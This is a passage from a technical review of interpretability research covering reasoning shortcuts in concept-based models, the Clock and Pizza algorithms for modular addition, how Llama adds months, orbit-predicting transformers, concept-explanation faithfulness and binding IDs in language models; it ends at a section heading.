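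The identification theorem describes what happens when the count is zero. Every model that then achieves the highest possible likelihood has the intended semantics, provided it meets one more assumption, called extremality. Real extractors output probabilities, so a model could hedge between two concept combinations $c$ and $c'$ that lead to different answers. Extremality requires that hedging never makes the model more confident in an answer than committing would:

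$$\max_y \omega(\lambda c + (1-\lambda)c')_y \;\le\; \max\left(\max_y \omega(c)_y,\ \max_y \omega(c')_y\right)$$

Here $\omega$ is the rule applied to probabilities, and $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, is the weight on $c$. Bortolotti and colleagues show that this holds for several popular designs.

The theorem would secure the content of the concepts as well as the rule. The value $\alpha(g)$ is an average of the extractor's outputs over all images with the true concepts $g$. It can only be one definite combination if practically every such image gets that combination, which leaves no fractional values to carry leaked information. However, the theorem applies to models that have reached the optimum on the full data distribution, and trained networks only approach it. It also assumes that the list of concepts is complete for the task and that the image shows every concept clearly, which fails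 when, for example, a pedestrian is hidden behind a van.

### What trained models learned

Bortolotti and colleagues tested the theory on three tasks, training each model five times without concept labels. The first task was adding two digits, which provably has no shortcuts when the model reads each digit separately. When the rule is given, this is because a pair of identical digits $d$ has the label $2d$, which the extractor can match only by outputting $d$ for each. The second task was predicting the parity of the sum, this time with every kind of pair in the training data. The third used Clevr, a collection of computer-generated scenes, with classes such as "contains a large cube and a large cylinder".

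DeepProbLog, a neuro-symbolic system, received the correct rule, while the CBM had to learn one. Before scoring the concepts and the rule, the researchers matched the learned concept values to the true ones as closely as they could.

| Task | Model | Label F1 | Concept F1 | Rule F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | DeepProbLog | 0.98 | 0.99 | given |
| Addition | CBM | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Parity | DeepProbLog | 0.99 | 0.43 | given |
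| Parity | CBM | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.54 |
| Clevr | DeepProbLog | 0.99 | 0.25 | given |
| Clevr | CBM | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.01 |

The addition results agree with the theorem, but they depended on a small term in the CBM's training that encourages the model to spread its predictions over all concept values. Without this term, the label score on addition was still 0.98, but the concept score fell to 0.74 and the rule score to 0.37. The task had no shortcuts for that model to learn, so presumably the model had not reached the optimum or did not satisfy extremality.

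The low concept scores on parity are to be expected, because a parity label contains nothing that separates a 3 from a 7, so a model could learn the digits from it only by luck. And because the training data contained every kind of pair, a model that extracts parities and combines them by XOR will also be right on new pairs. Two other systems that learned their own rule behaved much like this. They scored 0.80 on a measure of how many true concept values the extractor merges, which is consistent with merging ten digits into two. That is a failure for anyone who wants to reuse the digits for addition, but not for someone who only needs the parity. The rule scores have a similar weakness, because the researchers tested the rule on all hundred pairs of digits, including values that the extractor may never output.

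They then tried several remedies that don't need labels. One makes the model redraw the image from its concepts and some extra variables for style, another spreads the predictions over all values, and the third, contrastive learning, requires altered copies of an image to receive the same concepts. On the parity task, none improved the concepts or the rule beyond what concept labels achieved, even in combination, though contrastive learning did stop the extractor from merging digits. Rule labels were similarly ineffective.

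Even when the rule is given, keeping the digits distinct is not enough to ensure that a model learns the right concepts from the parity task. There are 5! × 5! = 14,400 ways to shuffle the even digits among themselves and the odd digits among themselves, and all of them preserve the information in the image and fit the parity labels.

### Labels and anchor images

In theory, full concept labels fix wrong concepts by forcing $\alpha$ to be correct. But this only guarantees correct detection, which is already assumed in the five conditions. It doesn't guarantee a correct rule, as the score of 0.40 on the missing pairs shows, or correct content, since a correctly rounded score can still leak information. Concept labels help much more when a person has written the rule, because then the meaning of the concepts is the main thing left to fix.

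Labelling every image is expensive, so Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, label a handful. Their extractor turns each image $x$ into a vector $f(x)$ and compares it with a prototype $\mu_c$ for each concept value $c$, which is the average vector of the labelled examples:

$$p(c \mid x) = \frac{\exp(-\|f(x) - \mu_c\|^2)}{\sum_{c'} \exp(-\|f(x) - \mu_{c'}\|^2)}$$

Training on the remaining images still rewards concepts that fit the rule, but it now adjusts each image's vector relative to the labelled images, whose meaning is known.

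The researchers tested this on MNIST-EvenOdd, in which the model learns to add digits from a restricted set of pairs where both digits are even or both are odd. Using one labelled image per digit as an anchor raised DeepProbLog's concept F1 from 0.04 to 0.96. Labelling every 4 and 9 in the training data instead gave 0.01, as did spreading predictions over all values, but combining these two methods also gave 0.96. On Kand-Logic, a task with coloured shapes, anchors raised the score from 0.25 to 0.94. However, an ordinary network first trained on augmented copies of the same labelled images reached 0.91 on that task, so most of the improvement came from having the labels.

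The results on real dashcam images were poor. With 126 labelled images and 21 concepts, the concept score on the driving task BDD-OIA rose only from 0.08 to 0.16. The theory behind the method assumes that images with the same concept value form a separate cluster, which is plausible for handwritten digits but much less plausible for reasons to brake in city traffic.

Galván-López and colleagues combine anchors with a search through the concept combinations that fit each label. They tested their model on pairs of one even and one odd digit, which never occurred in training. It recognised 96% of the digits, compared with 27% for an earlier search method without anchors. In an ablation on small Sudoku boards, removing the anchors lowered the F1 score for judging boards from 88.5% to 32.0%, but keeping only one candidate combination per board instead of several lowered it further, to 2.7%. These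 results don't quite support their conclusion that the anchors are the main reason for the model's success.

In both studies, a person supplied the rule and the design determined how the model used it. Anchors fix the meaning of the concepts with little effort, at least on simple images. If the model also had to learn the rule, anchors would leave it as unconstrained on missing combinations as full concept labels do. Neither remedy ensures binding. Where binding matters, as in the Clevr scenes, the models crop out each object and process it separately.

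### Finding the symmetries in advance

When the rule is explicit, researchers can look for shortcuts before training a model. Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026), in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, use a solver to list every assignment of concepts that satisfies the rule. In their simplest example, a network has four outputs that should stand for the digits 0 to 3, with each digit belonging to exactly one output. The only other constraints, which come from the training labels, are that the first and last outputs add up to 3 and the middle two add up to 3. One pair must therefore be 0 and 3 and the other 1 and 2, but either pair can be either set of digits, in either order. Eight assignments fit, and the seven that differ from the intended one are shortcuts.

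Shortcuts of this kind are symmetries of the rule. Some can be found by swapping two concept values and checking whether everything still fits, as it does when the middle outputs trade places. Takemura and colleagues prove that no swap fits if a task has no shortcuts, but that a task can have shortcuts even when no swap fits. For example, suppose three outputs must follow one another in a circle, with 1 after 0, 2 after 1 and 0 after 2. Every swap breaks the circle, but (1, 2, 0) and (2, 0, 1) fit as well as (0, 1, 2). Confirming that a task has no shortcuts is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast in all cases, though the solver took less than a second on each of eight benchmark tasks.

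The list of shortcuts also bounds how many labels would remove them. With $k$ shortcuts and $r$ concept values, removing them takes at least $\lceil \log_r(k+1) \rceil$ labels, and at most one for each output on which the assignments disagree. The example with four outputs needs at least $\lceil \log_4 8 \rceil = 2$ labels. Two are enough because one determines the first pair's digits and their order, and the other determines the order of the second pair.

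On MNIST-EvenOdd, the solver found 35 shortcuts, and all but one merged some of the digits. In theory, requiring the model to redraw the image from its concepts should remove those 34. But when Andolfi and Giunchiglia trained DeepProbLog with this requirement, the model still merged digits and its concept score was 0.07.

For BDD-OIA, the repair procedure had to fix the meaning of all 21 outputs one by one, which is no better than defining every concept by hand. But the researchers derived the constraints from a few synthetic samples, and the real training data might exclude more shortcuts. On SDD-OIA, another driving task with 21 outputs, the procedure still failed after 100 steps. This is puzzling because each step fixes an output that was still free, so 21 steps should be enough.

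A clean result from the solver shows that the labels and the rule allow only the intended concepts, but not that a particular network has learned them. The method doesn't apply to models that learn their own rule.

A model that still has shortcuts could at least express uncertainty between them. When the car stops for a pedestrian, for instance, the model could give equal probability to "red light only" and "pedestrian only". Many systems can't do this. *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption* (2025) shows that models that treat concepts as independent can only rarely represent this uncertainty. If the two concepts are independent and each has a probability of 50%, there is a 25% chance that neither is present, in which case the car would drive on. Training penalises this, so the model learns to commit to one reading.

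### Fixing which concepts can reach which answer

When a model learns its rule, the designer can restrict that rule in advance. In CREAM, the model introduced in *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues, 2025), the designer draws a graph of permitted links among concepts and from concepts to labels. Masks enforce the graph by setting all other connections to zero. In a clothing image task, for example, the label "T-shirt" can depend on the concept "tops" but not on "shoes".

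The benefit was clearest with an incomplete list of eight concepts. A classifier given their true values could identify only 60% of the pictures. An ordinary CBM reached 91.2%, so its scores must have leaked information beyond the concepts, while CREAM reached 57.1%. Accuracy rose to 90.3% when the researchers kept the links among concepts but let every concept reach every label and dropped the requirement that some concepts exclude each other. Every variant that kept the restricted links to the labels stayed near 57%. After the researchers completed the list by adding three concepts for the seasons, CREAM scored 92.3% and the CBM 92.0%, so the restriction did not reduce accuracy there.

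The masks give fairly strong control over use, because a label can depend only on the concepts the designer has linked to it. They also help with content, but the evidence for that is weaker. Kalampalikis and colleagues measure leakage as accuracy above what the true concepts allow, and a model below this ceiling could still be leaking a little.

The masks can allow links from both switches to the lamp, but they don't determine whether the lamp follows OR or XOR. The links among concepts also don't fully guarantee that the model computes them in the graph's order. In the graph, "clothes" leads to "tops", but CREAM computes the "tops" score from the hidden activations behind "clothes", not from the "clothes" score itself. Correcting "clothes" therefore changes "tops" only if the software first works out which hidden activations would have produced the corrected score.

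CREAM can also have a side channel, which passes information from the image to the labels without going through the concepts. With the incomplete list, the side channel raised accuracy from 57.1% to 92.4%, close to the 92.7% of an unrestricted network. During training, the researchers switch it off at random so that the model learns to rely on its concepts when it can. They also measure the share of the model's predictive power that comes from the concepts, and recommend keeping that share above one half. But with the side channel on, the graph no longer guarantees that an answer came through the permitted concepts.

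## Different computations over the same concepts

An auditor can tell whether a lamp model computes OR or XOR by showing it two raised switches, because the two functions give different answers. Comparing answers doesn't help when two networks start from the same concepts and give the same correct answers but compute them differently. Neither network needs to be faulty, so this isn't a joint reasoning shortcut. The best-studied case is addition on a clock face.

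### Clock and Pizza

Modular addition keeps only the remainder after division by a fixed number $p$. On a clock $p$ is 12, so 8 + 6 = 2. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained small transformers to do this with $p = 59$. The networks had to learn a vector for every number, and these vectors usually lay on circles:

$$E_a \approx [\cos(wa),\ \sin(wa)], \qquad w = 2\pi k/p$$

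The whole number $k$ sets how far apart consecutive numbers are on the circle. With $k = 1$ they are adjacent, as on a clock, and with $k = 17$ they are 17 places apart. A probe for a number's place on the circle should work equally well on all of these networks, but they don't all use the circle in the same way.

Some use the Clock algorithm, which Nanda and colleagues had already found in a similar network:

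1. Place $a$ and $b$ on the circle.
2. Multiply their coordinates to get the point at the sum of the two angles, using identities such as $\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$.
3. Compare that point with the point for each candidate answer $c$. The score (logit) of $c$ is $\cos(w(a+b-c))$, which is highest for the correct answer.

Others use what Zhong and colleagues call the Pizza algorithm:

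1. Place $a$ and $b$ on the circle, as before.
2. Average the two points. The midpoint lies inside the circle, at $\cos(w(a-b)/2)\,[\cos(w(a+b)/2),\ \sin(w(a+b)/2)]$.
3. Double the angle of the midpoint, which requires an absolute value but no multiplication of the inputs, and compare the result with each candidate. The logit is

$$Q_{abc} = |\cos(w(a-b)/2)|\,\cos(w(a+b-c))$$

The two formulas differ only in the first factor, which depends on how far apart $a$ and $b$ are. For example, to add 8 and 6 on an ordinary clock, where each hour is 30°, we start with angles of 240° and 180°. The Clock algorithm adds them to get 420°, which is the same as 60°, the position of 2. The Pizza algorithm uses the midpoint between the two numbers, which is at 210° and 0.87 of the way from the centre to the edge. Doubling 210° also gives 420°, so the answer is again 2, but with a lower score.

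| Sum | Difference | Clock logit for 2 | Pizza logit for 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 + 7 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 + 6 | 2 | 1 | 0.87 |
| 9 + 5 | 4 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 10 + 4 | 6 | 1 | 0 |

In the last row the two numbers are directly opposite each other. Their midpoint is the centre of the circle, which has no direction, so the Pizza algorithm gives every candidate a score of zero. With 59 numbers no two are exactly opposite, but some pairs nearly are. Networks compensate by using several circles with different spacings. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in a Pizza network, it answered 32.8% of the sums correctly, and with three circles it answered 91.4%.

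Which algorithm a network learned depended largely on its attention, the mechanism that moves information between positions. Ordinary attention can weight one input by an amount that depends on another, which makes multiplication easy, and the network with ordinary attention learned the Clock. When the researchers fixed all the attention weights at the same value, the network learned the Pizza. There were sharp transitions between these extremes. Many networks ran several imperfect copies of the Pizza in parallel.

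There is strong evidence that the second network isn't a Clock. After isolating single circles, Zhong and colleagues compared both formulas with all of the network's logits. The Pizza formula explained 99% of the variance and the Clock formula 75%. They also measured how a logit responds to small changes in each of the two input vectors. The two responses should match if the network averages the vectors, but generally not if it multiplies them. Their similarity was 0.99 in this network and 0.33 in the one with ordinary attention.

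They had checked that the network doubles the angle but had not explained how. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, found that its neurons together approximate an integral:

$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} \text{ReLU}\left[\cos\left(\tfrac{w}{2}(a+b)+\phi\right)\right]\cos(wc+2\phi)\,d\phi = \tfrac{2}{3}\cos(w(a+b-c))$$

Each neuron contributes one thin rectangle under the curve, at its own value of $\phi$. The computation turns an input containing half the angle $w(a+b)$ into a result containing the full angle.

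Yip and colleagues also explained why the logits of complete Pizza networks look more like the Clock's than the formula predicts. The networks make some use of circles with twice the spacing. Points that are opposite each other on the first circles coincide on these, so the second circles supply a signal where the first ones fail. An auditor who checked only whether the final logits depend on $a - b$ could therefore mistake a Pizza for a Clock, though the difference is much clearer when one circle is isolated.

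### One algorithm or two

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that Clock and Pizza are two versions of one algorithm. They start from the Chinese Remainder Theorem, by which several small remainders can determine a larger one. If a number between 0 and 90 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. Each remainder narrows the answer down to a set of evenly spaced numbers, and only one number is in both sets.

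Although 59 is prime and can't be split into smaller factors, the networks do something similar with approximate sets. The Pizza network that Zhong and colleagues analysed used circles with $k$ equal to 17, 3 and 44. On the first circle, numbers that differ by 7 are neighbours, because 7 × 17 = 119, which is one more than twice 59. Neighbours differ by 20 on the second circle and by 4 on the third. The first circle therefore gives high scores to the right answer and to numbers 7 or 14 away from it, the second to numbers 20 or 40 away, and the third to numbers 4 or 8 away. Only the right answer gets the highest score on all three.

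This works however the network combines $a$ and $b$ on each circle. McCracken and colleagues prove that the number of circles needed grows only with the logarithm of $p$, and they found the predicted pattern in networks with one to four layers, including both designs that Zhong and colleagues used. They compare the situation to breadth-first search, a standard method for exploring a set of linked points, which is the same algorithm whichever data structure the program uses to store its list of points.

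In a follow-up, *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), much the same group, make the stronger claim that the two designs implement the same algorithm through geometrically and topologically equivalent representations. They compared hundreds of circuits and treated all the neurons for one representation as a single object.

Whether Clock and Pizza are two algorithms or one depends on the level of description. Both networks compute the same function from pairs of numbers to answers, but so does a table that lists every sum. Describing them as intersecting approximate sets excludes the table but doesn't distinguish Clock from Pizza. That difference appears only in a description of what happens to the coordinates on one circle, where Clock multiplies and Pizza averages. The measured differences in gradients and logits remain, but the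 2025 papers dispute that they are deep enough to count as separate algorithms.

An auditor therefore has to choose a level of abstraction before asking whether a model reasons as expected. This includes choosing an alignment map, which matches internal states to the algorithm's variables. The abstract algorithm is probably enough for judging whether the network generalises to new sums. But anyone who plans to prune the network needs to know about $a - b$, because removing a circle from a Pizza network would do the most harm to its answers for particular pairs of numbers.

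### Adding months in base 10

Large language models also arrange some concepts in circles, including the months and the days of the week. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) studied how Llama-3.1-8B, a language model from Meta, answers questions such as "What month is six months after August?" They found that it adds six and eight to get 14, as in ordinary arithmetic, and then converts 14 to February. It does not move six places around the circle of months, as the results on modular addition might suggest.

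They first looked for the place where the model combines the month with the number of months to add. For each quantity, they searched for a small set of directions in the activations where swapping only the components along those directions between two prompts changes the answer as expected. For example, moving the month from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should produce "December". Just before the second half of layer 18, swaps of the month and of the number both succeeded more than 95% of the time. Just after it, the success rate for the month was about 80 percentage points lower, and swaps of the answer worked almost perfectly. The model evidently combines the month and the number in the second half of layer 18, at the last position of the prompt.

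Probes found a circle of months at the word "August" throughout the model. But at the last position, they didn't reliably find a circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25, well after the addition.

In the most informative experiments, the researchers swapped activations between questions about months and ordinary sums. When they moved the result of "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". On questions about months, this worked about as often as the model normally answers correctly. They also moved the result of "six months after August" into an unrelated sum. In over 60% of these swaps, the model gave the expected number, such as 14, or that number plus 100, and it never answered with a month. The extra hundred may appear because sums of months are always small, so their representation doesn't have to include a hundreds digit.

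After these swaps, the model also gave different answers for sums that lead to the same month. Sums of 3 and 15 both lead to March, but the model gave 3 for one and 15 for the other. On a circle of 12 months, 3 and 15 would be the same point, so the model can't have been using that circle at this stage.

The mechanism also helps explain the model's mistakes. Llama answered 82% of the questions about months correctly when the number to add was at most 12, and most of the errors came from questions that pass the end of the year, such as "two months after December". These questions require an extra conversion if the model adds first, whereas a model that rotated around a circle of months would have no obvious reason to do worse on them. When the model got a month wrong, as with "twenty months after October", its internal sum was still correct in 63% of swaps, so an auditor who saw only the circle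 would have looked for the fault in the wrong place.

Llama represents the sum by its position on circles with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, rather than on the circle of months. It uses the same circles for months, weekdays, hours and plain numbers. For 18:00 plus four hours, one group of neurons represents that the sum, 22, is even, and another that it leaves remainder 2 when divided by 5. In layer 18, only 28 neurons perform most of this computation. Switching them off reduced accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the other neurons in that part of the layer reduced it only to 86%.

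Feucht and colleagues had to make the edited features ten times as strong as normal to change answers by editing the circles directly, which suggests that other parts of the model also represent the sum. Some of the swaps from addition into weekdays and hours succeeded only moderately often, at 40% or more. The study covers one model and only questions that count forwards, and it doesn't explain how the model turns 14 into February. Still, the swaps show that this model doesn't use its circle of months to do the addition, even though the circle looks well suited to it.

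### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

In the arithmetic experiments, researchers traced the calculation inside the network, whereas Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, studied how a network behaves when it learns something new. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on ten million simulated solar systems until it predicted the planets' next positions almost perfectly ($R^2$ above 0.9999). Kepler could also predict orbits accurately, by fitting ellipses, without knowing about gravity. The researchers wanted to know whether the transformer had also learned something like Newton's mechanics.

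Their test, the inductive bias probe, is not a probe in the usual sense. It doesn't read anything out of the activations. The researchers fine-tune (briefly retrain) the model on many small datasets whose labels depend only on the true state of the system, then examine its predictions for new inputs. A model that organises its knowledge around the state should treat inputs with the same state alike and inputs with different states differently. For yes-or-no labels, the two measures are

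$$\text{R-IB} = P[\hat m_D(x) = \hat m_D(x') \mid \phi(x) = \phi(x')]$$

$$\text{D-IB} = 1 - P[\hat m_D(x) = \hat m_D(x') \mid \phi(x) \neq \phi(x')]$$

where $\phi(x)$ is the state and $\hat m_D$ is the model after training on dataset $D$. Both are needed, because a model that always gave the same answer would get a perfect score on the first and zero on the second.

The state of an orbit consists of masses, relative positions and relative velocities. Because these vary continuously, the researchers compared the transformer's predictions with those of an "oracle" that received the true state. They fine-tuned the transformer on 100 datasets of 100 examples each. It often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar ones.

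They then trained it to predict the force of gravity, which should be easy for a model that already uses Newton's law, $F \propto m_1 m_2 / r^2$. The predictions were poor. A program that searches for formulas to summarise the predictions found a different one for each of five samples. One was $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, and three of the five didn't include the distance. The same program found Newton's law every time when given the oracle's predictions.

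Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample, which seems too literal. All five samples were drawn at random from one fine-tuned network's predictions on one test set, so the formulas probably differ largely because of the search program, which had no simple law to find. They are good evidence that the predictions didn't follow Newton's law, but only weak evidence that the predictions followed five different laws.

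The researchers did not report an ordinary probe of the orbital model. They argue that several descriptions of the state may be decodable from a network, and that a probe can't show which one the network uses. Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, repeated the orbital experiment with such a probe. They could linearly decode the force from the network before fine-tuning, with a correlation of 0.91 on solar systems unlike those in training. The same probe on the raw input reached 0.45. After fine-tuning, the network's own force predictions had a correlation of only 0.05 with the true force. They conclude that fine-tuning had overwritten the knowledge it was supposed to reveal.

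This is a serious objection to the method. The oracle shows that the task was solvable from the true state, but it was a simple nearest-neighbour method, so it doesn't show what fine-tuning does to a large network. Internò and colleagues found that fine-tuning made speed and distance, but not mass, harder to decode. They attribute this to data in which every star had the same mass. That explanation fits the first force experiment, which used only our solar system, but it fits the formulas less well because they came from fine-tuning on thousands of systems with stars of different masses.

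Their positive result also doesn't show that the network used the force to predict orbits. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, trained transformers on simpler orbits and varied how many past positions each could attend to. They decoded two sets of concepts from each network, the force and the parameters of the ellipse.

| Past positions visible | Force ($R^2$) | Ellipse parameters ($R^2$) |
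|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

Both kinds of network predict orbits, but the one with the longer context is more accurate over long stretches. Liu and colleagues interpret the network with the shorter context as Newtonian and the one with the longer context as Keplerian. If they are right, force can be decoded with an $R^2$ of 0.9 even from a network that works by fitting ellipses. Internò and colleagues decoded force from Vafa's network with a correlation of 0.91, which corresponds to a lower $R^2$ of about 0.83, so their result is no reason to think that the network was Newtonian.

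Liu and colleagues suggest a different reason for the original failure. The transformer received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate symbols and had to learn which symbols were close together in space. In the released network, a linear probe recovered the coordinates from the symbols' vectors with an $R^2$ of only 0.86. A network with such an imprecise representation of position can't easily calculate distances, let alone a force that depends on their square. But even with exact coordinates and a long history of past positions, the networks still tended to use ellipses.

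Their interpretation also rests on probes and not on interventions. It is more convincing for the network that sees only two positions, because over a short time step $\Delta t$ the next position is approximately

$$r_{t+1} \approx 2r_t - r_{t-1} - GM\frac{r_t}{\|r_t\|^3}\,\Delta t^2$$

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last one is gravity. A network that predicts well from two positions has to compute something close to that last term. With 100 positions, it could predict in other ways, and finding out which it uses would require changing the decoded quantity and seeing whether the prediction changes. *The Objective Decides* (Liao and Cao, 2026) ran this kind of test on networks trained on mechanical systems, circuits and fluid-like equations. Energy and other conserved quantities were almost perfectly decodable from the networks but had no causal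 effect on the prediction of the next state.

### Surrogates and how well they match

The Clock and Pizza formulas are surrogates, explicit functions that recombine extracted concepts into a prediction. Anyone who explains a model by its concepts relies on a surrogate, even if only implicitly. An explanation that lists "wheel", "window" and "headlight" with an importance for each suggests that adding them up gives "car". If the sum doesn't resemble the model's output, the explanation has the wrong rule, the wrong concepts or both.

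Kumar and Ahuja, in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, a paper from the 2026 computer vision conference CVPR, checked seven methods that discover concepts in image classifiers automatically. Their surrogate is simply the weighted sum that such an explanation implies:

$$\hat y_i = \sum_k \alpha_{i,k}\, P(h; V_i)_k$$

Here $P(h; V_i)_k$ is the strength of concept $k$ in the activations $h$, $\alpha_{i,k}$ is its importance for class $i$, and $\hat y_i$ is the predicted logit. The main error measure compares the surrogate's probabilities with the model's over all classes. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they don't overlap at all.

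Earlier evaluations used more powerful surrogates. One reconstructs the activations from the concepts and feeds them into the model's last layer, and another trains a small neural network with about a million parameters to recombine the concepts. To test these surrogates, the researchers took a perfect explanation, made from the weights of the model's last layer, and randomised it.

| Surrogate | Perfect explanation | Random importances | Random concepts too |
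|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.000 | 0.862 | 0.883 |
| Reconstruction | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.882 |
| Trained network | 0.865 | 0.865 | 0.125 |

The reconstruction ignores the importances, so it can't reveal that they are wrong. The trained network did far better with random concepts than with the real ones. This resembles the leaky bottleneck models that stayed accurate when Park shuffled their concept labels. If the function that recombines the concepts is flexible enough, its success is weak evidence that the concepts or their stated importances are right.

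None of the seven methods matched the original model closely. These are the results for five of them on photographs of objects, with five concepts for each class.

| Method | Same top answer as the model | Error over all classes |
|---|---|---|
| ICE | 98.9% | 0.628 |
| CRAFT | 90.6% | 0.878 |
| MCD | 99.4% | 0.426 |
| HU-MCD | 99.7% | 0.384 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 99.2% | 0.195 |

Agreement on the top answer isn't enough to validate an explanation. Even the explanation with random importances agreed with the model on 97.5% of the images. Similarly, the Clock formula picks the right answer for every sum, but it fits the Pizza network's full set of logits much worse than the Pizza formula does.

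The surrogates ranked the classes poorly. The correlation between their ranking and the model's own was 0.37 for the sparse autoencoder and below 0.15 for the other methods. Some of the error might come from surrogates being too confident or not confident enough, but that can't explain the poor ranking. Kumar and Ahuja suggest that many methods fail because they find a class's concepts using only images of that class, so the concepts are unreliable on all other images. For several methods, adding more concepts barely reduced the error or even increased it.

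They tested only the last layer, where the model's rule is a weighted sum, so a perfect match was possible. At an earlier layer, the rule includes everything the later layers do, so a weighted sum could fail to match it even with perfect concepts, as it would if the rule were XOR.

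## Binding properties to objects

Even when a weighted sum of concepts matches the model's output, it also doesn't record which property belongs to which object. In the earlier example where only the red switch connects to the lamp, probes for "red", "white", "up" and "down" would give the same results whichever of the two switches is up. A network that correctly predicts whether the lamp is on has to represent the pairing of color and position somehow.

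### A duck on a capybara

Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, discuss networks that represent a scene as the sum of its feature vectors. In such a network, a duck perched on a capybara and a capybara perched on a duck have the same representation, because addition ignores order. One repair is to multiply each vector by a matrix for its role before adding:

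$$r = Ax + By$$

Here $x$ is the animal on top and $y$ is the one underneath. In a small example with four dimensions and unit vectors $e_1$ to $e_4$, duck is $e_1$ and capybara is $e_2$. The matrix $A$ leaves vectors unchanged, and $B$ sends $e_1$ to $e_3$ and $e_2$ to $e_4$.

| Scene | Plain sum | $Ax + By$ |
|---|---|---|
| Duck on capybara | $e_1 + e_2$ | $e_1 + e_4$ |
| Capybara on duck | $e_1 + e_2$ | $e_2 + e_3$ |

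The two scenes now differ, and the network can use the first coordinate to determine whether the duck is on top. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two random rotations would work nearly as well. Attention layers in a transformer do something similar when they multiply one token's information by a matrix and add the result to another token.

But this repair gives every animal two vectors. An SAE trained on many such scenes, with the two animals varying independently, would find $e_1$ and $e_3$ as separate features, and a person naming them from the pictures that activate them might well call both "duck". Wattenberg and Viégas call these duplicates echo features. With $m$ concepts and two roles there are $2m$ features, and each further role adds $m$ more.

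Duplicates can make the best vector for predicting differ from the best vector for steering. To detect a duck anywhere in the scene, a probe has to add up both copies, so its direction is $e_1 + e_3$. But the network's output may depend on the two copies by different amounts:

$$\text{output} = c_1 r_1 + c_3 r_3$$

Among pushes of equal length, one along $c_1 e_1 + c_3 e_3$ changes this output most. This direction matches the probe's only if $c_1 = c_3$. If the output depends only on whether the duck is on top, $c_3$ is zero, and a push along the probe's direction has 71% of the effect of an equally long push along $e_1$.

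Wattenberg and Viégas imagine a similar case in a language model with a layer that copies information from each word to the next. The last word of a prompt is typically harmless, so a toxicity probe trained on it could find only the copied vector, while the model's next word might depend more on the original vector. Such cases might explain some of the mismatches researchers have found between probes and interventions, though correlations in the data can also cause them.

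Some relational information might not appear in a list of features at all. A database can link two records by giving them the same ID, and a network could similarly link "duck" and "red" by adding the same tag $t$ to both:

$$z_{\text{duck}} = v_{\text{duck}} + t, \qquad z_{\text{red}} = v_{\text{red}} + t$$

If the tags were random and changed from text to text, the average activation at "duck" would be the same for red ducks and white ones. A linear probe at that word couldn't find the colour, because only the matching tags would link "duck" to its colour word. Wattenberg and Viégas call information that such methods miss "dark matter".

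A network could also represent each pair of concepts by a product of their vectors. A thousand concepts would then give up to a million features, many of them too rare for an SAE to learn. Some SAEs find very specific features, such as one for prepositions in scientific texts and another for prepositions in texts about poetry. But like the "red triangle" feature, these features may only reflect the size of the SAE's dictionary.

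### Binding IDs

Wattenberg and Viégas describe their arguments as conjectural, but there is good evidence that language models use some kind of tag. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, gave LLaMA-30B, an early model from Meta, texts in which Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand. They then asked which city one of them lives in. They proposed that the model adds matching tags, which they call binding IDs, to both members of a pair:

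$$Z_{\text{name}} = f(\text{name}) + b(k), \qquad Z_{\text{country}} = g(\text{country}) + b'(k)$$

Here $k$ is the pair's place in the text. The two tags can be different vectors, as long as the model can match them. To answer a question about Bob, the model would find the country whose tag matches Bob's.

To test this, they estimated the difference between the first and second tags by averaging activations over 500 samples, which cancelled out the particular names and countries. They then used this difference to switch the tags without changing the names or countries.

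| Tags switched | Accuracy for first person | Accuracy for second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Countries | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Names | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Both | 0.97 | 0.99 |

Only the two cities counted as possible answers, so an accuracy of zero means the model chose the other person's city every time. Switching both sets of tags made them match again. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect.

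The tags also worked across tasks. When Feng and Steinhardt erased the tags in texts with three people, accuracy fell to about chance. Adding tags taken from texts about coloured shapes raised it to 0.71, compared with 0.88 for tags from the original task and 0.31 for random vectors.

These results suggest that the tags aren't random. If the second pair had a different tag in every text, averaging over hundreds of texts would have cancelled out the tags along with the names. A probe could therefore find the tag, but it would mean something like "second pair", which isn't a property of Bob or of Thailand.

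Models don't rely on these tags for every task. Feng and Steinhardt gave another model multiple-choice questions in which, for example, "C" stood for "Negative" and "A" for "Positive". They then copied in activations from the ends of the option words in a prompt with the two letters swapped. This almost completely reversed the model's choice of letters. The option words appeared in the same order in both prompts, so their binding IDs should have been the same. The model must therefore have stored information about the letter at the option word.

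### Tags that record order

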